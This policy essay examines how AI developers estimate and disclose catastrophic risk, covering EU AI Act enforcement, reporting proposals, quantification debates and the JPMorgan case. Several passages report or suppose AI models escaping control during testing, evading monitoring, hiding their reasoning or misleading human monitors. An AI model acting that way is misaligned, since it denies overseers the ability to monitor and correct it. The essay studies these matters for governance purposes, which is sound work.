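The chapter refers to a company's "management body", which has an executive function and a supervisory one. In a Delaware company, these correspond roughly to the senior executives and the board of directors. The chapter presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if it adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks:

| Who | Responsibility |
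|---|---|
| A board committee or another independent body | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risks their work creates |
| An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Monitors the process and has the assessments done |
| A head of internal audit or similar | Tells the board or independent body whether the process is adequate |

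This means bad news can reach the directors by more than one route. At NASA, one project manager could keep the Challenger engineers' objections from his superiors. Under the chapter's arrangement, an executive who has no product to launch would also follow the assessment.

However, the board must receive assurance only about the process, and no clause expressly requires directors to receive the model report or its estimates. An auditor could truthfully tell the committee that staff had followed every step, without mentioning that the staff had found a substantial chance of disaster. The AI Office might then know more about the risk than the directors do. Anthropic avoids this by sending each risk report to its board under its own policy.

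Arguably, a committee can't oversee risk assessment without seeing the results. The chapter also lists access to information among the resources that people with these responsibilities need, and signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) acknowledges that the allocation of responsibilities is what most needs clarifying in this commitment. It offers a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

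Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. Possible signs include staff being free to challenge decisions, anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are examples, so a company could follow the chapter without running a survey.

### The power to ask

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand the documents a provider has drawn up, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s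 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Lawyers can reply for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than SB 53 allows.

If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can itself evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). In extreme cases, it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a spokesman warned in September after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

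The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. One set went to leading developers and covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

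The Commission sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She dated the new questions to 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), although Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had contacted both companies in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since, which is the closest any reported question has come to asking for a risk estimate.

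KultureGeek reported that the companies replied on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the investigation that Fischer and Presta had described earlier was apparently not yet formal.

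The companies may argue that the Act's exemption for research applies because the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission succeeds, the Act would apply to more of the period before a model's release than the deadline for model reports suggests.

### What a developer could file in words

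Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that might escape human control. In its model report, it rates the probability of serious harm "unlikely" and the impact "high". It adds that the probability would be "possible" without safeguards, that the model remains below the company's most dangerous capability tier, and that its reasoning would no longer hold if the model learned to evade monitoring. It attaches its test scores and an outside evaluation, but does not give a numerical probability of catastrophe.

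Whether the developer can lawfully file this depends on what its staff have already estimated:

| What the staff have produced | Is a rating in words enough for the model report? |
|---|---|
| Only ratings in words | Yes, if the method is state of the art |
| A 2% yearly risk from the formal analysis | Probably not |
| A 2% yearly risk in a few researchers' messages, outside the formal analysis | Probably, if the formal analysis considered the same evidence |

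In the second case, the word "unlikely" is accurate, since people use it for anything well below 50%. But the chapter requires the report to describe the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". The 2% figure is clearly relevant because "unlikely" covers such a wide range. The company would find it hard to justify leaving the number out of the report after calculating it.

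The fine expressly set for misleading information appears to cover answers to the Commission's requests rather than model reports, and the Code is voluntary. A misleading report would mainly be evidence that the company had failed in its duty to assess risk. But the AI Office could then request every numerical estimate of this risk that the company holds. If the company's answer omitted the 2% estimate in its formal analysis, the answer would be incomplete and the company could be fined. The company might dispute whether the researchers' messages were necessary for assessing compliance. If its staff had never written down a number, it could truthfully reply that it had none.

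## What a rule on risk estimates could require

A developer can probably satisfy American and European law without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers, campaigners and one developer have proposed rules that would give outsiders more information. Only some of them want developers to calculate probabilities, and they differ on who should see the results.

### Who would report what, and to whom

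*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell the government how they build and use their models, what dangers and near misses they have found, and what safeguards they have. Other developers and independent experts would receive the information about dangers and safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details of development, and developers would receive it only if they contributed information themselves. The paper leaves open when reports would be due, which could be a set number of days before or after a release, or whenever a model crosses a threshold for capability or risk. Its list of what to report includes risk assessments, but it describes these as the results of safety tests, so a developer could report everything on the list without estimating how likely a disaster is.

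In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use them too. They list 15 questions for developers, including how long the models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would give the public a summary and give regulators or trusted outsiders the details. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. None of the 15 questions is about the probability of harm, so if safety staff put the yearly risk from an internal model at 2%, the company could answer every question truthfully without disclosing that estimate.

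SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies on how they manage risk, proposes in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that each developer set and disclose a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as probability multiplied by severity. SaferAI argues that developers already choose a tolerance whenever they decide that a model is safe enough, but leave it unstated. In its example of a typical argument about whether safeguards are adequate, one person fears a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, finds that acceptable. More tests of the model wouldn't settle this disagreement. SaferAI also suspects that some developers already make such estimates privately but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious. It gives no evidence for this, though the explanation is plausible.

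*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a later paper mostly by SaferAI staff, suggests one way to divide the work. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a system for deployment. Under this arrangement, the regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* started with the company's own tolerance.

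Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the simplest demand, that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI before they release one. He calls this the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the first atomic test in 1945 after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts of the interview give three in a million, nine times as high.

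Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This figure assumes that somebody builds such an AI, so a board can't use it to judge how dangerous its company's current model is. He hopes that if several companies calculated a figure together, it would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

Anthropic has reportedly drafted a federal bill that would make outside evaluators responsible for warning the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report from October 2026 that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.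 Having evaluators report to the department would prevent an executive from softening their finding. But a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe might not count as imminent, and the reported terms don't include a probability. The bill would also override some state laws, including some of California's.

| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | When | Probability required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Developers | Government, with part going to experts and other developers | Left open | No |
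| Charnock and colleagues | Developers | Regulators or trusted outsiders, with a public summary | Every 90 days or after a significant change | No |
| Touzet and colleagues | Developers, with independent auditors | Regulators | Before a regulator certifies a system | Yes, where feasible |
| Tegmark | Developers of superintelligence | Not specified | Before release | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | Commerce Department | Within 72 hours of an assessment | No |

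### What a usable estimate contains

Touzet and colleagues use a definition of risk from safety engineering that has three elements: what could happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Directors and regulators need several more details before they can use an estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's staff use an unreleased model for research and worry that it could escape their control. They break the danger into three steps:

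- a 5% chance that the model makes a serious attempt to get around its controls within a year
- a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attempt
- a 2% chance that a missed attempt leads to a catastrophe

The central estimate of the risk is 5% × 10% × 2%, or 1 in 10,000 a year. But the staff are unsure about every step, and their upper values are 20%, 50% and 10%. Multiplying those gives 1 in 100, which is 100 times the central estimate, although each upper value is four or five times its central value.

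If the regulator's limit were 1 in 1,000, the central estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be well below it, but the upper estimate would be far above it. An executive who reported only the central estimate would be accurate but would conceal what matters most for the decision, which is that the risk could be far above the limit.

Besides the range, the regulator needs to know how likely the upper values are. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise the central value is right. If the three steps are independent, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three upper values are right, and the average risk is about 1 in 3,900. If the upper values are always right together, the average is about 1 in 900, which is over the limit. They could easily be right together, since a model that was better at deception might be more likely to try to escape, to avoid detection and to do damage afterwards.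 Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

A complete report of this estimate could fit in a short table:

| Part | Entry in the example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of control causing over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Readers might think it means extinction |
| Period | The next 12 months | Readers might take a yearly risk for a lifetime one |
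| Model | The newest internal model, as staff use it now | The figure might cover only released models |
| Assumptions | Monitoring stays on, and the model gets no new access | Nobody would know how much depends on safeguards |
| Range | 1 in 10,000, with an upper value of 1 in 100 | The risk might look safely below the limit |
| Method | Eight assessors estimated three steps separately | Critics couldn't find the weakest step |
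| Dissent | One assessor thinks monitoring would miss half of all attempts | An average would hide the objection |
| Change | Up from 1 in 50,000 six months ago, because the model hides its reasoning better | A fivefold rise could go unnoticed |

The last entry could also determine when a report is due. Charnock and colleagues admit that nobody has properly defined the "significant change" that would trigger an early report. One option they discuss is a change that invalidates the company's published argument that its models are safe. A threefold rise in the estimate would be a simpler trigger, but it would work only if the company kept its estimates up to date.

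The example also shows how a risk tolerance becomes a safety requirement. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and tests suggest that the next model has a 20% chance of attempting to escape, up from 5%. If the last step stays at 2%, the developer must improve its monitoring until it misses no more than 2.5% of attempts. SaferAI wants developers to derive pairs like this one, linking each level of capability to the safeguards it requires. The developer would then have to defend the numbers it used to derive the pair. Today, outsiders often see a capability threshold with no explanation of how it was chosen.

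### The case against existential-risk probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers shouldn't rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models. They don't think a probability counts as a reason, or that anyone can give a good reason to believe this kind of forecast.

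Forecasters usually start from similar past events. A car insurer has records of thousands of comparable drivers, and its estimate might change by about 20% depending on which records it uses. Extinction from AI has no comparable record. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether humans could control a superintelligent machine.

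Good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent theory for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance. This is also the main weakness in Tegmark's analogy, since Compton's question was about nuclear physics and physicists had equations for it.

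Risk estimates must then rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less.

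Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's record doesn't help in deciding whether to trust her estimates of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second is just as good except that she never gives an answer below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. Someone could therefore estimate a one-in-a-million danger at 1% and still have an excellent record.

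They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, and averaging their answers doesn't remove a bias they share. Officials may misread the result. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Since extinction would be so terrible, even a made-up 1% can seem to justify halting AI development.

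This is a strong case against restricting AI because of a survey average, but a much weaker one against disclosure. A regulator can learn from a 2% estimate whether a company's safety staff are worried, even if nobody can verify the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make decisions, and they want published forecasts to come with a clear explanation of the process and evidence. They also think forecasting milestones in AI progress is useful, which fits the European code's requirement to predict when models will reach the next risk tier.

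Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasters overestimate AI risk may not apply to companies. They deliberately left out the reasons forecasters might underestimate it, because they were answering people who want restrictions. At NASA, the low estimates of risk came from management, and SaferAI expects developers racing each other to underestimate risk too. A reader of their essay also objected that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary.

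### What scenario modelling can add

Many serious failures would be far less severe than extinction, and some have useful precedents. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion in damage, ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe. SaferAI has modelled AI-enabled cyberattacks by estimating the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. Its researchers first estimated these values for attackers without AI, then asked nine cybersecurity experts how much an AI model of a given ability would change those values.

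The experts used structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting probability judgements from several people and recording where they disagree. They gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Narrow questions like these are easier to answer than a question about the fate of humanity, and critics can point to the number they think is wrong.

The total can still be badly wrong if the model leaves out something important. For example, defenders might improve their security after the first few attacks, or criminals might attack more often once the attacks prove profitable. Experts who agree on every step could therefore still disagree about the total. Asking them directly for the total would let them use everything they know, but it would hide their reasoning. A developer could reasonably produce both estimates and explain any large gap between them.

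The possibility of a missing scenario matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. In the three-step example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the staff have overlooked something crucial, and that the risk would then be 5% a year. This alone adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the central estimate. The 1% would have to be a guess because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong.

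Supporters of quantification often answer that nuclear engineers made progress despite having the same problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first big probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study found that small faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and small faults led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year. SaferAI argues that producing even poor early estimates forced experts to publish their methods, which outsiders could then improve.

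The comparison with reactors is limited because engineers design a reactor from parts whose failures they can study separately, while developers can explain only a little of how a trained AI model works inside. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore also want research into AI systems that developers can prove safe, since an estimate alone is a poor substitute for a guarantee against the worst outcomes.

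How much weight to give an estimate therefore depends heavily on the harm:

| Harm | Main evidence | How strong is the reliability objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | Many past attacks and tests of models | Moderate, and stronger for the rarest attacks |
| Attack with a known biological weapon | A few past attacks and laboratory studies | Fairly strong |
| Loss of control that kills dozens of people | Escapes during testing, but no disaster on this scale | Strong |
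| Human extinction | Almost entirely judgement | Very strong |

### Numbers or reasons

If every developer had to report its risk estimate as a number, a regulator could compare each estimate with a limit and calculate the total risk, which it couldn't calculate from ratings such as "low". For example, ten models that each have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 have a combined yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. SaferAI also argues that regulators would find it easier to set one risk tolerance than to keep rewriting capability thresholds as the technology changes.

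But a compulsory number may be worthless, like the one NASA gave the Galileo reviewers. Developers could also copy each other's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters will start from published estimates and adjust them slightly, so the numbers could converge without new evidence.

The reasons behind an estimate are harder to copy than the number and easier to check. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's employee survey because it could see how the company had run it, and would have learned much less from "1 in 10,000" alone. But if a company gave only its reasons, directors would have to guess what it meant by "low" risk.

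A sensible rule would always require developers to explain their risk ratings and define them numerically. For example, "low" might mean an annual probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. According to Touzet and colleagues, the British government's National Risk Register similarly sorts threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks into categories of probability and impact. Developers would still have to judge which band a risk belongs in, but they would have to change the label if the risk rose by a large amount.

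The rule could require more where the evidence is better. Regulators could reasonably insist on a calculated range for the risk of large cyberattacks. Making every developer invent a probability of extinction would mostly produce meaningless numbers, so it would be better to require developers to disclose any estimates their staff have already made, along with the disagreements among them. However, this would give companies a reason to discourage staff from writing such estimates down.

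### Confidential or public

Developers have fair reasons to want to file privately. A description of their monitoring could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, get past it. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own research.

These concerns apply much more to the reasoning than to the result. Knowing that staff put the risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 doesn't help anyone break into a company. A developer could therefore publish the harm considered, the period covered, the estimated range, a general description of any dissent, and the change since the last estimate, while giving regulators the details of each step. The public would have a number without much of the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor rightly want. An outside reviewer with full access could partly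 make up for this by saying publicly whether it agrees, as METR has done for Anthropic.

Liability is harder to deal with. A company that reports a 1 in 100 risk, goes ahead and then causes a disaster has given the victims' lawyers written proof that it knew of the risk. Confidentiality may not help, because a court can order the company to hand over the report. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability that arises from reporting, along with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. If the protection were too broad, a company could escape responsibility for a danger just by reporting it. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for its decision to go ahead.

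Publication could also put the most honest developer at a disadvantage. If one company publishes a risk estimate of 1 in 100 and a competitor uses a looser method to get 1 in a million, customers and investors may prefer the competitor, even if its model is more dangerous. Common definitions and a shared publication date would reduce this problem. Tegmark's idea of a consensus figure would go further, but it would hide disagreement between companies, just as averaging hides disagreement within a company.

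Kolt and colleagues propose removing companies' names from sensitive reports before other developers see them. They concede that readers might guess the company from the tests it describes, and with perhaps 5 to 15 developers at the frontier, they often would. They also suggest a deposit that each developer pays on joining and gets back gradually as it reports in good faith. This would make it costly to join, collect competitors' information and contribute little.

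Kolt and colleagues write that an agency receiving confidential reports needs secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence. It also needs a duty to read the reports, which California's emergency office lacks for risk summaries. A rule could name an official who must read each estimate and reply in writing within, for example, 30 days. If nobody replied, the developer's board would know that the government had not looked at the estimate and that silence did not mean approval.

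## How withheld or softened estimates can be found

A rule requiring developers to disclose risk estimates achieves little if nobody can tell when an estimate is missing. At the American bank JPMorgan Chase, investigators eventually worked out what managers had known and kept from directors and regulators, but by then the bank had lost more than $6 billion. The investigators also had the power to read the bank's email.

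### A halved risk figure at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The office measured its exposure by value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so a value at risk of $132 million meant it expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

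In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on value at risk and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The portfolio was no safer, and traders went on to enlarge it. It lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

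The office's staff argued for the change because they thought the old model overstated the risk. But the new model ran on spreadsheets that people updated by hand, and JPMorgan's own reviewers later found an error in one of them. The spreadsheet calculated the relative change in a rate by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 10 to 12, the right answer was 2/11, or about 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 2/22, or about 9%. The reviewers concluded that the error probably lowered the value at risk, but they couldn't tell by how much. It may well have been an honest mistake, but managers who wanted to get back under a limit had little reason to look for it. JPMorgan dropped the model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

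The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised JPMorgan's main bank and had dozens of examiners stationed there. According to the Senate report, JPMorgan left the portfolio's results out of routine reports to the OCC, did not mention that the portfolio had tripled in early 2012, and at first denied that it had trouble valuing it. The subcommittee also blamed the OCC for not questioning the new model or following up repeated breaches of risk limits.

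What the directors missed was mainly about prices. The SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013) lists facts that the bank admitted, including these:

- By late April, senior managers knew that JPMorgan's investment bank used much more conservative prices for the same kind of derivatives. Those prices would have added about $750 million to the office's first-quarter losses.
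- Trading partners valued some positions at $500 million less than the office's traders did.
- Some executives had reservations about signing the internal certificates that supported the ones the chief executive and finance chief had to sign by law.

Managers had also learned from internal reviews that the group responsible for checking the traders' prices was ineffective and too close to the traders. They did not adequately update the board's audit committee on any of this before the bank filed its first-quarter report.

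### How investigators found out, and what they enforced

Journalists reported in April 2012 that a JPMorgan trader in London had taken very large positions, and the losses soon became public. Investigators therefore knew where to look. Canellos (2013), in *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan*, said SEC staff analysed millions of documents, questioned dozens of witnesses and used inboxes and calendars to reconstruct what happened in the first half of 2012.

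The Senate investigators had a spreadsheet in which a junior trader had recorded, on several days in March, the difference between the prices the office reported and the midpoint of market prices. By 16 March the difference was $432 million. The authorities charged the trader and a supervisor with fraud but dropped the charges in 2017. Whatever the traders intended, investigators could measure the difference because someone had written down both figures.

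The SEC fined JPMorgan for misstated accounts and inadequate internal controls. One of those controls required managers to tell the audit committee about significant weaknesses in financial reporting, according to the SEC order. Canellos called informing the board a "cardinal rule" of corporate governance, but the SEC could enforce it here because the withheld facts cast doubt on what the bank was telling investors.

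The Federal Reserve, which supervised the parent company, acted on broader grounds. The Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013) cites the bank's failure to properly inform its directors and the Federal Reserve about risk management weaknesses that managers had identified. Penalizing that failure comes close to imposing a duty to report known dangers to the board and the regulator. Four agencies together collected about $920 million, roughly 15% of the trading loss.

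Like JPMorgan, an AI developer could halve a risk estimate by changing the model used to calculate it, but nobody could later use market prices to correct the figure. JPMorgan's trading partners also had their own valuations and demanded collateral when they disagreed with the bank's. An AI developer has no counterparty with money at stake on whether the chance of losing control of an AI model is 0.1% or 1%.

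### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller who can prove a product's quality should find it hard to stay silent. The same argument applies to risk. Suppose five developers have estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 1,000, and a regulator knows that each has an estimate but doesn't know the figure. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 3 in 1,000. The developers with estimates of 1 and 2 therefore gain by disclosing them. The remaining three average 4, so the developer with 3 discloses too. The last two average 4.5, so the developer with 4 also discloses, and the regulator can infer that the remaining estimate is 5.

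Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this no longer holds if some of the silent firms may have nothing to disclose. If we add five more developers who have made no estimate, and their models carry an average risk of 3 in 1,000, the developers with estimates of 4 and 5 can stay silent. The regulator sees seven silent companies with an average risk of about 3.4 in 1,000 and can't tell which two are withholding estimates. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before March 2011, because it did not know TEPCO's tsunami calculation existed.

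The practical remedy is to tell recipients that an estimate is being made before they learn the result. A developer could add each risk assessment to a list for its board when the work starts, so that the board could see if one was abandoned or left unfinished. Leading medical journals adopted the same idea in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Someone still has to check the list. The Senate subcommittee found that the OCC failed to notice when some of the investment office's monthly reports stopped arriving.

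Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that a firm could prove its figure. A developer can show a regulator that its staff wrote down a failure risk of 1 in 1,000, but it can't prove that the estimate is right or that staff didn't give a higher one in conversation.

### When disclosure discourages measurement

A company that must disclose what it learns about risks may choose not to investigate them. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analyse this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Customers are better off if firms must share the information they already have, but firms may gather more information if they can withhold bad results.

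Suppose a safety test is worth $5 million to a developer because it helps engineers improve the model. There is a 10% chance of a bad result, and disclosing that result would cost the company $100 million in lost sales and delays. Disclosing a good result costs nothing.

| Rule | Expected gain to the company from testing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 5 | Tests, and may hide a bad result |
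| Duty to disclose any result | 5 − 10% × 100 = −5 | Doesn't test |
| Duty to test and to disclose | −5 | Tests, if skipping the test would cost it more than 5 |

The second rule deprives the public of the warning and the engineers of the improvements. A legislator who fears this could instead make disclosure cheaper. The company would test voluntarily if disclosing a bad result cost less than 50, which is one argument for the safe harbour Kolt and colleagues propose. But part of the 100 may be sales the company ought to lose because the model is dangerous, and protection from lawsuits wouldn't restore those.

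A rule that requires testing also has to specify a good test. If the company can choose a weaker one that is worth 3 and has only a 1% chance of a bad result, it expects to gain 2 and can truthfully report that it tested. For a risk estimate, the equivalent of a weak test is a question with coarse answers or a panel known to be relaxed about the danger.

### Asking the staff and comparing the board paper

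A board can commission its own estimates of failure risk. Someone who doesn't report to the executives, such as the secretary of the safety committee, could collect anonymous estimates from staff at fixed intervals. The directors would then know that the estimates existed, and executives couldn't avoid an awkward result by never asking.

Suppose 20 people who assess a developer's newest internal model estimate the chance that it escapes control and kills more than 50 people in the next 12 months. They answer before seeing management's paper for the board. Their median estimate is 1%, while the paper gives 0.1%. Only two of the 20 estimated 0.1% or less.

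If 0.1% were the median staff estimate, each person would be about equally likely to fall on either side of it. The probability that two or fewer out of 20 would be at or below it would then be 211 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000. The real probability is higher because colleagues influence each other's answers, but chance is still a poor explanation for a tenfold gap. A board could decide in advance that any gap this large requires an inquiry, so that nobody has to accuse an executive to start one.

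The inquiry might well find an innocent reason:

| Possible reason | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The paper assumes a new safeguard that staff left out | Ask staff again with the safeguard included |
| Staff had a broader harm in mind | Give everyone the same written definition |
| The executive had seen newer evidence | Show it to the staff and repeat the question |
| Mostly worried people answered | Compare the number of replies with the number of people asked |

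A safeguard that removes 90% of the risk would explain the whole gap in the first row. If staff then lowered their median to about 0.1%, the executive's figure was fair, though the paper should have stated the assumption. If they lowered it only to 0.8%, the executive would have to explain the remaining gap. Whoever runs the inquiry should question the people who gave low estimates as well as those who gave high ones. Anthropic did not do this in the employee survey that METR criticised.

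The method can't detect a danger that the staff also underestimate, as the Challenger engineers apparently did. It may also miss something only three or four people know unless directors see the whole spread of answers. In a small team, people may worry that a manager will recognise their reasoning. Everyone may answer more cautiously if lawyers could later obtain the results.

### Staff who think executives underrate the danger

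A recent press report suggests that such a gap exists at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not measure it. On 24 November 2026, Axios published an article based on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Several employees said executives had grown out of touch with how severe the risks are, according to Freedom Bunker's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

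The employees' main concern was unreleased models that are much more capable than the public ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that the sources described tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control. Some of the staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

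OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when this was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had also delayed part of a recent model's training to strengthen security. Employees had told Axios that they feared leaders would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK noted that the article gave no response from executives to that allegation. The reported replies cover what the companies do with dangerous models but don't address whether directors have heard how worried the staff are.

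Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The accounts of the article don't mention any probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether staff and executives' estimates differ by a factor of two or a hundred. Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders also can't examine the unreleased models to judge who is right.

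Executives have also spoken out. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and two days before the Axios article OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on progress across the industry. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) describes the split as being over how fast AI should develop and whether humans can guarantee control of it. People can disagree about both while giving similar estimates for a particular model. The directors of the two companies could fairly easily check whether staff and executives give different estimates by asking both groups the same question.

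### Drafts and recorded dissent

When a board suspects that someone has softened an estimate, earlier drafts are the most direct evidence. If the estimate is 1% in Monday's draft and "low" in Thursday's, the board can use a record of changes to find out who made the edit and ask that person to explain it. A developer could keep every version of a risk assessment, with its comments, for a fixed period and let the safety committee open them without asking management.

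Drafts show only what people wrote down. An executive can ask for a lower figure in conversation before the first draft is written, and staff who know that the board reads drafts may write more carefully from the start. Many changes between versions are corrections, and if a director treated every lowered figure as a cover-up, staff would soon learn to avoid giving figures.

JPMorgan's system of internal certificates offers one possible way to record dissent without relying on drafts. Executives below the top level had to sign for their own part of the accounts, and some hesitated. An AI developer could ask the head of each assessment to sign a statement that the board paper fairly represents the team's estimate and its main disagreements. Refusing to sign is much easier than writing a complaint to the board, and it leaves a record. This works only if directors hear about the refusals, and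 JPMorgan's audit committee apparently did not hear in time.

### Meetings with directors, and audits

Directors can also talk to safety staff without executives in the room. In a ten-minute conversation, staff can raise doubts that nobody would put in a paper, and the director can ask what the paper left out. But staff depend on the executives for pay and computing resources, and may fear the consequences of speaking openly, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers say their former colleagues now do. Regular meetings with a changing group of staff would be safer than meetings on request, because staff could attend without being marked as complainers.

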